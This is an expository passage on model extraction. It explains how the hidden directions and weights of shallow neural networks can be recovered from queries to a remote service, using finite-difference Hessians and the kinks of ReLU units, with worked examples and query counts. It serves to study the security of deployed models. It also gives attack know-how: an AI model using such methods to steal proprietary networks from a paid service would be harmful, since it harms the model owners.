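# Recovering the hidden directions of a shallow neural network from queries, and what this means for model theft

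## What it means to recover a network's hidden directions from queries

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, connected by numerical weights that are set during training. Many companies keep their networks' weights secret and sell access through a remote service, where customers send inputs and receive outputs. Model extraction is the attempt to rebuild a network's weights, or at least its behaviour, from those inputs and outputs alone. In a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output, each hidden unit responds to the input along one direction in the space of inputs, and the network's output is the sum of those responses. Finding the directions and the responses is therefore enough to reconstruct the function.

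### The oracle and the sum of features

Research on the problem treats the remote service as an oracle that returns the model's output for any input the learner submits. The learner sees only these outputs, not the weights, intermediate values or training data, but can choose each input based on all the earlier outputs. The query complexity of an algorithm is the number of oracle calls it needs, as a function of the input dimension d, the number of hidden units n and the required accuracy.

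Real services differ in how much they return. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of access. The lowest, hard-label access, gives only the predicted class. The next three add confidence scores for the predicted class, for the few most likely classes, or for all classes. The highest gives the logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. Most of the theory of hidden directions assumes something like this highest level, with a real number returned for every input. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) allows that number to be off by up to some small ε at every input.

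The building block is the ridge function, a function σ(v·x) that depends on the input x only through its projection v·x onto one direction v. Its value does not change when x moves at right angles to v. Ismailov (2020), in *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks*, traces the name to Logan and Shepp's work on computerised tomography; people who study partial differential equations had long known the same objects as plane waves. By convention v has length 1. The one-variable function σ is the response function, and a sum of features is a function of the form

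f(x) = σ1(v1·x) + σ2(v2·x) + ... + σn(vn·x).

Every network with one hidden layer has this form. For an input x, unit i contributes ai φ(wi·x + bi) to the output, where wi is its weight vector, bi its bias, φ the activation and ai its output weight. Its hidden direction is vi = wi/‖wi‖, and everything else goes into the response σi(z) = ai φ(‖wi‖z + bi).

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and the activation ReLU(t) = max(0, t):

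f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(3x1 + 4x2 − 5) − ReLU(2x2) + ReLU(−4x1 + 3x2).

The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the hidden direction of that unit is (0.6, 0.8) and its response is 10 ReLU(z − 1). The other two directions are (0, 1), with response −2 ReLU(z), and (−0.8, 0.6), with response 5 ReLU(z). When a learner submits the input (1, 1), the three units contribute 4, −2 and 0, but the oracle returns only their sum, 2. This network is overcomplete, meaning it has more hidden directions (three) than input dimensions (two). People who study the internal workings of large models call this superposition. It rules out the easy approach of changing coordinates so that each hidden unit gets its own axis.

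### What counts as a successful extraction

Jagielski and colleagues sorted attackers by what they want from the copy. The least demanding goal is task accuracy, which means labeling real data correctly, with no need to repeat the target's mistakes. Fidelity requires the copy to agree with the target, mistakes included, on inputs from some distribution of interest. Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input. Exact extraction requires the same architecture and weights. Jagielski and colleagues included it only as a strawman, because no amount of input-output data is enough to achieve it for a ReLU network.

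The attacker's motive determines which goal matters. A thief who wants to avoid the cost of training may need only task accuracy. An attacker who wants to study the copy to fool the original, or to find out whether a given record was in its training data, needs at least fidelity. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) object that this scheme covers only the theft of behaviour from neural networks and omits, for instance, the theft of training settings. The objection is fair for the field as a whole but matters little here, because the target is always a neural network.

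Training a copy on a network's answers (distillation) can produce a good imitation on inputs like the test data but a poor one elsewhere. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier on the classifier's answers, varying only the random choices in training. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test images, but on only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs.

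The goal of recovering hidden directions is functional equivalence, reached through the parameters. Finitely many answers of finite precision cannot determine a real-valued function exactly, so the guarantees are approximate, and they differ in what they approximate. Carlini and colleagues, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of that set. Liu's guarantee bounds the error at every input within a chosen distance R of the origin. Neither condition constrains the weights directly, and Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues point out in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020) that two networks can compute nearly the same function with quite different parameters. A theorem about recovering directions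 therefore needs conditions that a theorem about outputs does not.

### What no sequence of queries can settle

Queries can't recover properties of a network that don't affect its outputs. The order of the hidden units doesn't matter, because the network sums their contributions. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weight by c also leaves the function unchanged, so the unit's scale can't be recovered. Writing the network as a sum of features removes this ambiguity, because the directions have length 1 and the responses absorb the scale. Queries also can't detect a dead unit, which never switches on.

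For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, these are usually the only ambiguities. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) credits Petzka and colleagues with proving that for generic parameters (all but an exceptional set), the function determines the weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. However, the sign of a direction is harder to recover than the line it lies on. A unit has a kink at each input where it switches on or off and the gradient of the output jumps. Because ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t), replacing v by −v in a unit changes the output only by a linear function, which leaves the kinks in the same place with the same jump in gradient. Observations near a kink therefore give the direction only up to sign, and an algorithm has to settle the sign from the function as a whole, by checking whether the leftover linear term fits.

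Sometimes the sign of a direction cannot be recovered. If the inputs can never be negative, a unit whose weights and bias are all non-negative never switches off, so it behaves as a linear function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that such units can absorb the linear terms left behind when other units reverse direction. If the response functions are arbitrary, the sign has no meaning, because the response σ(z) along v and the response σ(−z) along −v are the same ridge function.

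Queries cannot recover directions with a linear response, because different sets of directions can produce the same outputs. For example, the function x1 + x2 is a sum of two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with response z, but it is also a single feature along (1, 1)/√2 with response √2·z. If the response is constant, any direction produces the same outputs.

Quadratic responses raise the same difficulty. The function x1² + x2² is a sum of squares along the two axes, but it also equals (x1 + x2)²/2 + (x1 − x2)²/2, a sum of squares along the diagonals. *A representation problem for smooth sums of ridge functions* (2020) states that, in general, a polynomial of degree k − 1 in two variables can be written as a sum of ridge polynomials along any k directions, as long as no two are parallel.

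Polynomial responses are also the only ones that cause this ambiguity. If two different sums of features give the same function, their difference g is a sum of ridge functions that equals zero everywhere. Let u be a direction that occurs in only one of the two sums. For each other direction, we can choose a step b that is perpendicular to it but not to u, and replace g(x) with g(x + b) − g(x). This removes the ridge function along that other direction, because its value does not change along b. After we do this for every other direction, only a repeated difference of the response along u remains, and it must be zero. A continuous function whose repeated differences are zero for steps of every size is a polynomial.

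Liu closes this gap by assuming a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast each response can change. Squares and higher powers grow ever more steeply, so no fixed L holds for them on the whole line, and the only polynomials that satisfy the assumption are linear. Liu can therefore conclude that the individual features are identifiable even in superposition, provided their responses are nonlinear. Without the bound, this conclusion is false, as the sum of squares shows.

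Finite accuracy adds limits of its own. Two features with opposite responses along nearly identical directions v and v′ almost cancel: what remains is at most L‖v − v′‖‖x‖, and a learner with noisy answers may not see it. Theorems that promise the directions therefore assume a separation γ, a lower bound on the sine of the angle between any two of them. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example of cancellation within a single direction. The function

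F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ)

is zero everywhere except on the interval from a to a + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back. Three hidden units produce it, and a learner who does not know a needs on the order of 1/δ queries to hit the interval even once. No algorithm can find all such units within a fixed budget. Liu's theorem accordingly promises only those directions whose response departs from every linear function by at least the target accuracy.

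The output of a network with smooth activations determines its weights with less ambiguity. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) proves that the complete output of a tanh network determines the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight, up to reordering the units and changes of sign that leave the output the same because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). The proof extends the output to complex inputs. With the activation tanh(t/2), a first-layer unit with weight w and threshold θ becomes infinite at the points t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w for whole numbers m. The spacing of these points gives the size of w, and their offset from the imaginary axis then gives the size of θ. In deeper layers the infinities accumulate around those of the previous layer, and the proof works through the layers one by one. The theorem requires generic conditions, including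 that no weight is zero and that no two thresholds in a layer have the same absolute value. Fefferman and Markel presented the result as a statement about a network in a black box, but it proves uniqueness and doesn't provide a practical method, since finitely many measurements can't determine the exact output at complex inputs.

### Random examples and chosen inputs

The outputs determine the directions, but finding them can still be hard. In the standard model of learning, the learner receives pairs (x, f(x)) and has to produce a function close to f on average. It does not choose the inputs x, which come from a fixed distribution, commonly a Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to learn one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. The obstacle is computation, and most of the evidence for it concerns statistical-query algorithms.

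A statistical-query algorithm specifies a function of an example and receives the function's average over the distribution, correct to within a tolerance τ. It has no access to individual examples. These requests for averages are also called queries, but they are unrelated to oracle calls. Gradient descent, principal component analysis and methods based on moments use the data only through averages, so they all fit this model. In the correlational version, the algorithm can request only averages of the form E[f(x)q(x)], where it chooses a function q with values between −1 and 1.

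Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that any correlational algorithm that learns ReLU networks with k hidden units under Gaussian inputs needs either averages accurate to within d^(−Ω(k)) or 2^(d^Ω(1)) averages, where Ω(k) means "at least proportional to k". Estimating an average that precisely from random examples takes d^Ω(k) examples, so both options become impractical as k grows. The proof builds a function of two variables from 2k ReLUs, with its first k − 1 moments exactly zero, and places it in a random plane inside the d-dimensional input space. Exponentially many such planes give functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another. An average accurate to a moderate tolerance is near zero for nearly all of these functions, so it rules out very few. The construction needs output weights of both signs. For networks with positive output weights, the same paper gives an algorithm that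 runs in polynomial time while k stays below roughly the square root of log d.

Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, had earlier found an exponential lower bound for a wide class of activations, with a tolerance inversely proportional to the dimension. Liu summarizes this work as giving bounds exponential in the smaller of d and n. These bounds are strong evidence, but not proof, that learning from random examples is hard. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, point out that only restricted versions of the statistical-query bound exist for noise-free examples and one hidden layer; their own unrestricted bound needs two hidden layers. Lattice methods from cryptanalysis solve some learning problems that no statistical-query algorithm can. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer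 ReLU Networks* (2023) also mentions a non-correlational algorithm for general ReLU networks that runs in time polynomial in d. The bounds therefore rule out the usual methods but leave open whether some cleverer use of random examples would work.

A learner who chooses the inputs can avoid this difficulty. Each of the hard functions just described depends only on the projection of x onto a hidden plane, so its gradient, wherever it exists, lies in that plane. If the oracle's answers are exact, the learner can compute a gradient from d + 1 calls at neighbouring points, and two gradients from different linear pieces of the function will normally span the plane. About 2(d + 1) calls, plus the search for two suitable points, therefore reduce a problem that defeats every correlational algorithm to a two-dimensional one. The gain comes from comparing individual answers at neighbouring inputs,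 which averages over random data do not allow. Jagielski and colleagues make the same observation about their attack on ReLU networks.

The idea is older than the hardness results. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, studied networks of threshold units, each of which outputs one of two values depending on which side of a plane the input falls. Baum and Lang describe the procedure in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. It starts with two inputs to which the network gives different outputs, so the plane of at least one hidden unit must cross the line between them. The procedure queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still give different outputs, and repeats, so b queries locate a crossing point to b bits. It then finds d − 1 more points nearby on the same plane and solves a system of linear equations for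 the unit's weights.

Baum proved that this approach learns networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time. Blum and Rivest had shown earlier that fitting such a network from examples alone is NP-hard even with two hidden units. Baum had no proof for larger networks, because several plances can cross the same line and the search may keep finding some units while missing others. In experiments the method did much better than that worst case. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, Baum and Lang found at least 197 of the units in each of five trials. Cryptographers who now attack deployed networks still trace their subject to this work. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates the extraction problem to Baum's 1991 paper.

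For thirty years, no one had a polynomial guarantee for arbitrary ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Chen, Klivans and Meka proved one in 2021, for learning a copy whose squared error is small on average over Gaussian inputs. Liu's theorem of December 2025 extends polynomial query learning to nearly arbitrary activations. Making an exact copy can take far more queries. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks of depth two and width 3k that take on the order of p^k queries to extract exactly, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can have (256 for an ordinary digital image). Such a network can be non-zero on a fraction of at most p^(−k) of the inputs. An attacker who must match the network everywhere has to find those inputs, but a learner who only has to be right on average may miss them and still have a small error.

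Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every polynomial-size ReLU network above a certain constant depth, even if it can query any input and only has to reach a modest average error. Their proof embeds pseudorandom functions in the networks, and no efficient procedure can tell the outputs of such functions from random ones. It is not known at what depth, between one hidden layer and that constant, learning becomes hard. Chen and colleagues tie this question to the old problem in circuit complexity of how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

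## Reading directions from the second derivatives of a smooth network

When the response functions are smooth, a learner can estimate the network's derivatives by comparing its outputs at nearby inputs. First derivatives are enough to find a single hidden direction. With several units, they give only the space the directions span, so the learner needs second derivatives to identify the individual directions.

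### One hidden direction

For a single ridge function f(x) = σ(v·x), the chain rule gives ∇f(x) = σ′(v·x) v. The gradient is a multiple of v at every input, so a single non-zero gradient gives the direction of v up to sign. Most methods for recovering ridge functions start from this formula, according to *On some aspects of approximation of ridge functions* (2014).

If f(x1, x2) = tanh(0.6x1 + 0.8x2), the oracle returns 0 at the origin, about 0.0059999 at (0.01, 0) and about 0.0079998 at (0, 0.01). Dividing the differences by the step of 0.01 gives (0.59999, 0.79998), which is almost exactly v = (0.6, 0.8). The same procedure takes d + 1 queries in d dimensions. Once the learner has v, it can tabulate σ by querying the inputs tv for a range of numbers t, because f(tv) = σ(t).

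The number of calls this takes in the worst case depends on what the learner knows beforehand. Doerr and Mayer (2019), in *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube suffers from the curse*, credit Cohen and colleagues with first studying the question for errors measured at every input. Cohen and colleagues took inputs from the cube [−1, 1]^d and assumed that the components of v are non-negative and add up to 1 (a different scaling from length 1). If σ has r bounded derivatives and N is at least d, then N calls bring the error below a constant times N^(−r). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of d + ε^(−1/r) calls. A function of one variable needs ε^(−1/r), so the unknown direction adds only d. If a few components of v are much larger than the rest, fewer than d calls can be enough.

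This method depends heavily on the assumption about signs. The components sum to 1, so the projection at the input (t, t, ..., t) is t, and the learner can read off σ(t) before it knows anything about v. Doerr and Mayer removed the assumption and found that, unless a few components dominate, the error stays above a fixed constant until the number of queries reaches the order of e^(d/8). Choosing inputs randomly or adaptively doesn't help. To see why, suppose that every component of v is 1/d or −1/d, with unknown signs, and that σ is zero up to 1/2 and rises after that. For any given input in the cube, at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the sign patterns produce a projection of 1/2 or more, so nearly every query returns zero.

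Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010), in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, allow any signs and put a condition on the slope instead. They query points in the unit ball, and the number of queries they need depends on α, the average of σ′(v·x)² over the unit sphere. They also show why some such condition is necessary. The response σ(z) = 8(z − 1/2)³ for z above 1/2, and zero below, reaches 1 at x = v, but on the sphere it is non-zero only on a small cap around v. Exponentially many such caps fit on the sphere without overlapping, so a learner may need exponentially many queries to find out that the function isn't zero everywhere.

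If σ has a non-zero slope at 0, α doesn't shrink as d grows, because the projection of a random point on the sphere onto v is typically about 1/√d, so most random points land where the slope is useful. The algorithm draws random points on the sphere and, at each one, takes steps in M random directions instead of along all d coordinates. It then reconstructs the gradient by compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a vector with few large components from few measurements, and keeps the longest gradient it finds. When the absolute components of v have a bounded sum, reaching an error δ below 1/log d takes on the order of (δα)^(−3) calls, whatever the dimension. In a network, the bad case would be a unit with a large bias, which is flat at nearly every input the learner tries.

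### The space spanned by several directions

With n hidden units, the gradient is ∇f(x) = Σ σi′(vi·x) vi, a weighted sum of the directions vi with weights that depend on x. Gradients at enough different points will usually span the same space as v1, ..., vn. This span doesn't determine the individual directions, since (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) span the plane, but so do any two vectors in it that aren't parallel.

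The span is still useful because the output doesn't change when x moves at right angles to it. A learner who knows the span can therefore restrict its queries to n dimensions instead of d. An attacker can also use the span to disguise inputs. Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020), in *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*, recovered the span of a digit classifier's first layer and added large amounts of noise at right angles to it. The resulting images looked like noise, but the network classified them as digits with high confidence.

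Most earlier work on span recovery assumed that the gradients reach every direction in the span with some minimum strength. Jayaram and colleagues proved a weaker version of this for deep ReLU networks with k first-layer units, where k is less than d. Under two conditions on the weights, O(kd log k) queries give a subspace of the span with dimension at least k/2. The first condition is that random inputs switch on each combination of first-layer units with probability not far below 2^(−k). The second excludes weights that cancel exactly in later layers. The learner can choose all its queries in advance. Later layers may be very narrow, because different inputs switch on different ReLU units and so change the gradient. In a purely linear network, a narrow layer would hide most of the span.

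Recovery is guaranteed for only half of the span, and experiments showed that full recovery can fail when layers are very thin. It worked for more realistic shapes, including a network with 784 inputs and layers of 80, 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, where all 80 dimensions could be recovered.

### Separating the directions with two Hessians

The Hessian H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x. Differentiating the gradient once more gives

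H(x) = Σ σi″(vi·x) vi viᵀ,

where vi viᵀ is the d × d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth components of vi. If V is the matrix with the directions as columns and D(x) is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives σi″(vi·x), the same formula reads H(x) = V D(x) Vᵀ. Only D(x) depends on the input.

The eigenvectors of a single Hessian are generally not the hidden directions. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, and hidden directions are rarely orthogonal. Suppose, however, that n = d, that the directions are linearly independent, and that no second derivative is zero at a second point x′. Then

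H(x) H(x′)⁻¹ = V D(x) Vᵀ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ D(x′)⁻¹ V⁻¹ = V D(x) D(x′)⁻¹ V⁻¹.

The factor Vᵀ cancels, leaving a matrix that is diagonal in the basis of the hidden directions. Each vi is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue σi″(vi·x)/σi″(vi·x′). If these ratios are all different, the only eigenvectors are the vi and their scalar multiples.

Let v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.6, 0.8), with second derivatives 1 and 2 at x, and 2 and 1 at x′. Writing matrices row by row,

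H(x) = [[1.72, 0.96], [0.96, 1.28]],

H(x′) = [[2.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]],

H(x) H(x′)⁻¹ = [[0.5, 1.125], [0, 2]].

As expected, the eigenvectors of the product are the hidden directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalues 0.5 and 2. The eigenvectors of H(x) alone are roughly (0.78, 0.62) and (−0.62, 0.78), and neither is a hidden direction.

Quadratic responses show why the ratios must differ. Their second derivatives are constant, so H(x) = H(x′), the product is the identity matrix, and every vector is an eigenvector. This is the same ambiguity that arose with sums of squares, and it means the calculation gives no information about the hidden directions.

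Estimating a Hessian in d dimensions with forward differences takes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 calls, because the learner needs the network's outputs at x, at x plus one coordinate step, and at x plus two coordinate steps. Two Hessians in 100 dimensions therefore take 10,302 calls.

### Searching the span of many Hessians

If the ratios at the two chosen points are nearly equal, a small error in either Hessian can change the eigenvectors' directions greatly. In *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018) criticize earlier methods for a similar sensitivity to error. Those methods decompose one averaged matrix or tensor (an array with three or more indices, such as the array of all third derivatives). Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies instead collect Hessians at many random points and search the whole space of matrices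 that these Hessians span.

Every matrix in that space has the form Σ ci vi viᵀ. When the directions are linearly independent, its rank equals the number of non-zero coefficients ci, so the rank-one matrices are exactly the non-zero multiples of v1v1ᵀ, ..., vnvnᵀ, and finding them gives the directions. In the example, H(x) − 0.5H(x′) = [[0.54, 0.72], [0.72, 0.96]], which is 1.5 v2v2ᵀ, and H(x) − 2H(x′) is −3 v1v1ᵀ.

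Trying out combinations by hand is impractical with more than two units, so Fornasier and colleagues search by maximising the largest absolute eigenvalue among matrices in the space whose squared entries add up to at most 1. For a symmetric matrix, the squared entries and the squared eigenvalues have the same sum, so the largest absolute eigenvalue can reach 1 only if all the others are zero, which means that the matrix has rank one. The problem isn't convex, but when the directions are close to orthonormal, every local maximum lies near one of the matrices vi viᵀ.

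Directions that are far from orthonormal need a preliminary step called whitening. The learner finds a matrix W = Σ ci vi viᵀ in the space whose coefficients ci are all positive. Multiplying by W^(−1/2) turns the vectors √ci vi into an orthonormal set, and the search can proceed in the new coordinates. The whole procedure uses only matrices, which Fornasier and colleagues present as a correction to the view that directions at general angles require third-order tensors.

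Their theorem requires n ≤ d, linearly independent directions, responses with three continuous derivatives, and exact answers from the oracle. It also requires the gradients, averaged over the sphere, to reach all n dimensions of the span, and the Hessians to do the same for the space of matrices. The condition on the Hessians excludes two or more quadratic units, whose Hessian never changes. With N random points, the algorithm makes at most

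N [(d + 1) + (n + 1)(n + 2)/2]

calls. The first term pays for gradients in the full space, and the second for Hessians after the reduction to n dimensions. For d = 1,000 and n = 20 this comes to 1,232 calls per point, where a Hessian in the full space would take 501,501.

The method approximates every direction up to sign, and the function itself at every input in the unit ball. It fails with probability at most n·exp(−cN/(2C²n²)), where C bounds the first and second derivatives of the responses. If c stays fixed, N has to grow like n² log n, and the total number of queries like n² log n times (d + n²). But c depends on the strength of the gradients and Hessians in their weakest direction, which can shrink exponentially with d, as the cubic response in the 2010 paper shows. The number of queries is therefore polynomial for networks in which every unit is active near typical inputs, but not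 for all smooth networks.

### More directions than inputs, and more layers

When n exceeds d, the matrix V is no longer square and has no inverse, so the cancellation in the two-Hessian formula fails. A d × d matrix also has at most d linearly independent eigenvectors, too few to give n directions when no two are parallel.

The search for rank-one matrices also gets weaker. Symmetric 2 × 2 matrices form a three-dimensional space, so the matrices vi viᵀ of three different directions in the plane span all of it. The span then contains vvᵀ for every direction v in the plane, and the search can't tell the hidden directions from the rest. Larger d leaves more room, because the space of symmetric matrices has d(d + 1)/2 dimensions and n can exceed d without the matrices spanning all of it. Third derivatives leave even more room. For most choices of directions, a third-order tensor has a unique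 decomposition even when n is somewhat larger than d. However, Fornasier and colleagues point out that nobody knew how the algebraic algorithms for such decompositions behave under small errors.

They restricted their theorem to n ≤ d and left the overcomplete case to later work. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) lists one such work, a 2022 paper on identifying wide shallow networks with biases from finitely many samples.

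Other later papers extended the approach to networks with more layers. With a second hidden layer, the Hessian contains the first layer's matrices vi viᵀ and terms uuᵀ for the second-layer units. Each vector u is a mixture of first-layer directions, weighted by the slopes of the first-layer units at x, so it changes with the input. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives conditions under which such a network can be identified from a number of samples polynomial in the dimension, with some tolerance for perturbations. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) covers deeper networks, with the goal of using a number of samples roughly proportional to the size of the network.

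A more recent result covers deeper networks, but only a narrow class of them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overparameterization*, study networks whose units all raise their input to the same even power k ≥ 4. The units have no biases, all weights above the first layer are non-negative, and no layer is wider than the one before. These conditions make the output a convex function of the input.

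The two-Hessian calculation described above recovers the last hidden layer. Tang and colleagues exclude k = 2 because different sets of directions can give the same sum of squares, which would make this last stage ambiguous. For earlier layers they replace the Hessians with two averages. Suppose for simplicity that the first layer has as many units as there are inputs, and let W be its weight matrix. The learner uses a random walk, which works because of convexity, to sample inputs X uniformly from the region where f is at most 1. It then averages XXᵀ and ∇f(X)∇f(X)ᵀ separately. Because the power is even, flipping the sign of any one hidden unit's input leaves the function unchanged, so the cross terms between units average to zero. The second average times the first then has the form W·(diagonal)·W⁻¹, and its eigenvectors are the hidden directions.

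To recover the next layer, the learner has to choose that layer's input, then work backwards through the layers it has already recovered to find the network input that produces it. This requires taking kth roots, sometimes of negative numbers, so the network input may have complex components. The oracle doesn't accept complex inputs, but the network's output is a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree, so the learner can compute its value at a complex point from its values at a moderate number of real points.

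For a network with D layers of weights, first-layer width r and target accuracy δ, the number of calls grows like dr + r^(D² + O(D)) δ^(−2e), where e ≈ 2.718, ignoring logarithms and factors for how well-conditioned the weights are. Fitting the output as a general polynomial would take on the order of d^(k^(D−1)) calls, which is d^64 for k = 4 and D = 4. The new exponent grows much more slowly with depth, but it is still far too large for practical use. The bound for the first layer alone is r^13/δ², which is 10^15 for r = 10 and δ = 0.1. The learner also needs to know the architecture beforehand. The theorem is evidence that depth alone does not make recovery hard, at least for networks this regular.

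### The cost in precision

All these counts assume that the learner can get accurate derivatives, and a real service rounds its answers. The usual estimate of a second derivative along a direction u is

[f(x + hu) − 2f(x) + f(x − hu)] / h².

If each answer may be off by ε, the numerator may be off by 4ε and the estimate by 4ε/h². With ε = 10⁻⁶ and h = 10⁻², the estimate may be off by as much as 0.04. Estimates of mixed derivatives combine four answers and have the same error bound.

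A larger step reduces this error but makes the finite difference a less accurate approximation of the derivative. If the fourth derivative is at most 1, the approximation error is at most h²/12, and a step of about 0.08 minimizes the total error at about 0.001. In general, the smallest achievable error is proportional to √ε, so second differences lose about half of the correct digits. Central differences for a first derivative are more accurate, with an error of about 0.0001 for the same ε if the third derivative is at most 1.

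The separation γ between directions limits how much noise the method can tolerate. In the worked example, adding 0.04 to the mixed derivative in H(x) turns the estimate of v1 by 0.8 degrees and that of v2 by 1.5 degrees. But if two directions are only 10 degrees apart and both have second derivative 1, the smaller eigenvalue of the Hessian is 1 − cos 10°, or about 0.015. An error of 0.04 is more than twice that, and it makes the inverse in the two-Hessian formula meaningless.

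Fornasier and colleagues assume exact answers and say that noise on chosen queries would require significant changes to their result. Tang and colleagues don't need small steps, because a polynomial of degree q along a line is determined by its values at any q + 1 points, however far apart. Their algorithm tolerates its own errors from earlier layers, but they assume that the oracle returns exact function values and count each operation on real numbers as a single exact step.

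The learner can avoid dividing by h² by averaging over random inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, the average of the Hessian equals the average of f(x)(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, so the learner can estimate it from function values alone. Independent noise in the answers then averages out. Fornasier and colleagues use a more general version of this identity for learners who can't choose their inputs but know the distribution they come from. However, averaging can hide the directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues built networks with vanishing low-order moments to defeat correlational algorithms, and the averaged Hessian of these networks is zero.

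The method does not work on ReLU networks. A ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink, where it doesn't exist, so the network's Hessian is the zero matrix at almost every input. A second difference with step h gives 1/h when centred on the kink of ReLU(z), which is 100 for h = 0.01, and 0 when centred at least h away. Algorithms for ReLU networks therefore search for the kinks, such as the one in Daniely and Granot's *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021). Liu's method for arbitrary activations uses Fourier transforms.

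## Reading directions from the kinks of a ReLU network

The Hessian methods fail on a ReLU network, but at a typical kink only one hidden unit switches on or off. A learner can therefore find a kink and compare the gradients on its two sides to recover that unit's direction without separating it from the others.

### One kink at a time

Take a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = 2 ReLU(3x1 + 4x2 − 5), and move along the line (t, 0). The output is 2 ReLU(3t − 5), which is zero up to t = 5/3 and then rises with slope 6. The learner doesn't know this formula but can find the kink by bisection. The slope is 0 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 4, so there is a kink in between. At t = 2 the slope is 6, so the kink lies between 0 and 2. At t = 1 it is 0, so the kink lies between 1 and 2, and so on.

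Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov shorten this search in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. If an interval contains a single kink, the function there consists of two straight lines that meet at the kink. The learner can compute both lines, and so their crossing point, from the value and slope at each end of the interval. In the example, the lines y = 0 and y = 6t − 10 meet at t = 5/3. The learner checks the result with one more query at the crossing point. If the output doesn't match, the interval contains several kinks and the bisection continues.

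The learner then measures the gradient on each side. At (1, 0) and its neighbours (1.01, 0) and (1, 0.01), the output is zero, so the gradient is (0, 0). At (2, 0), (2.01, 0) and (2, 0.01), the outputs are 2, 2.06 and 2.08, so the gradient is (6, 8). The difference, (6, 8), is the unit's weight vector (3, 4) times its output weight 2. Dividing this difference by its length, 10, gives the hidden direction (0.6, 0.8). The kink (5/3, 0) has projection 1 onto this direction, so the response is 10 ReLU(z − 1), and the learner has recovered the whole unit.

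These differences give the exact slope for any step that stays within one linear piece, whereas for a smooth network they would only approximate the derivative. If each answer may be off by up to ε, a slope measured with step h may be off by up to 2ε/h, so the learner can reduce this error by making h as large as the piece allows.

With several hidden units, subtraction removes all but one of them. Close to a kink of one unit, each of the others is either on at both sides or off at both sides, so it contributes the same amount to both gradients. The network with three units from the beginning,

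f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(3x1 + 4x2 − 5) − ReLU(2x2) + ReLU(−4x1 + 3x2),

has the following gradients along the line (t, 1 − t):

| Range of t | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | first, second, third | (2, 9) |
| −1 to 3/7 | second, third | (−4, 1) |
| 3/7 to 1 | second | (0, −2) |
| above 1 | none | (0, 0) |

The gradient jumps by (−6, −8), (4, −3) and (0, 2). These are positive or negative multiples of the hidden directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The learner has found three directions in two dimensions, which the Hessian methods could not do. A random line almost surely crosses the kinks of every unit, but the line (t, 1) misses the second unit's kinks because it runs parallel to them.

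### Settling the signs

The learner cannot tell the sign of each direction from the jump, but it can tell the sign of the output weight. The slope along the line rises at a unit's kink if the unit's output weight is positive and falls if it is negative. In the example, the slopes are −7, −5, 2 and 0. The slope rises at the first two kinks and falls at the third, which matches the output weights of 2, 1 and −1.

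If the hidden directions are linearly independent, the learner can find the side of the kink on which each unit switches on with a few more queries. For a direction v, the learner picks a vector z perpendicular to every recovered direction except v, then takes small steps from v's kink along z and −z. All the other units keep their values, so the output changes only on the side where v's unit switches on. Carlini and colleagues use this test when a layer has no more units than inputs.

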